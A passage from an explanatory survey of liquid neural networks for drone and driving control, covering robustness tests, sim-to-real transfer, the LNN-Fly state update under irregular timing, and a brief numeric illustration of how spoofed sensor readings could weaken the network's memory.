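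They also added noise to recorded images and changed their brightness, contrast and colour. The closed-form network's calculated flight path changed least. This was an open-loop test, because the images stayed the same wherever the network steered. As the first example showed, sensitivity to fixed input does not determine how large an error can grow in flight.

Later work also tested liquid networks in unfamiliar conditions. Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid network policies in a realistic simulation of an indoor scene and flew them outdoors on a real quadcopter (*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, 2024). *Evaluating Domain-Shift Generalization of Liquid Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving* reports that liquid networks trained on small indoor vehicles transferred much better to full-scale outdoor driving than gated recurrent networks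 did.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, studied irregular timing, a disturbance that matters especially to networks with a state. Their drone avoids obstacles with a laser scanner, and its state follows

$$h_{k+1} = \alpha_k\, h_k + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{\omega_k}{\omega_k+\lambda_k}\,\kappa_k, \qquad \alpha_k = e^{-(\omega_k+\lambda_k)\,\Delta t_k}$$

for each entry of the state. Here $\Delta t_k$ is the measured time since the last update, $\kappa_k$ is the value towards which the state moves, $\omega_k$ is the speed of that movement, and $\lambda_k$ is an extra rate of forgetting that the network computes from its input. After a longer gap, the old state automatically counts for less.

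In simulation, the policy tolerated slower control, sparse observations and irregular update intervals better than the alternatives. On a real drone, it completed all 20 indoor flights at varying update rates, though so few flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

An attacker may also be able to exploit the forgetting mechanism. With $\omega = 1$ per second and no extra forgetting, 37% of the old state remains after one second. If false scanner readings pushed $\lambda$ up to 9, less than 0.01% would remain, and the state would settle at a tenth of its target value. The drone could then lose track of the way round an obstacle. Mamba has a similar weakness, as described earlier. The fact that $\alpha_k$ never exceeds 1 does not prove that the network is stable, because $\kappa_k$ and $\omega_k$ also depend on the old state. Huang and colleagues tested random timing errors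 rather than errors chosen to cause a crash, and no optimised attack on a liquid controller appears to have been published.
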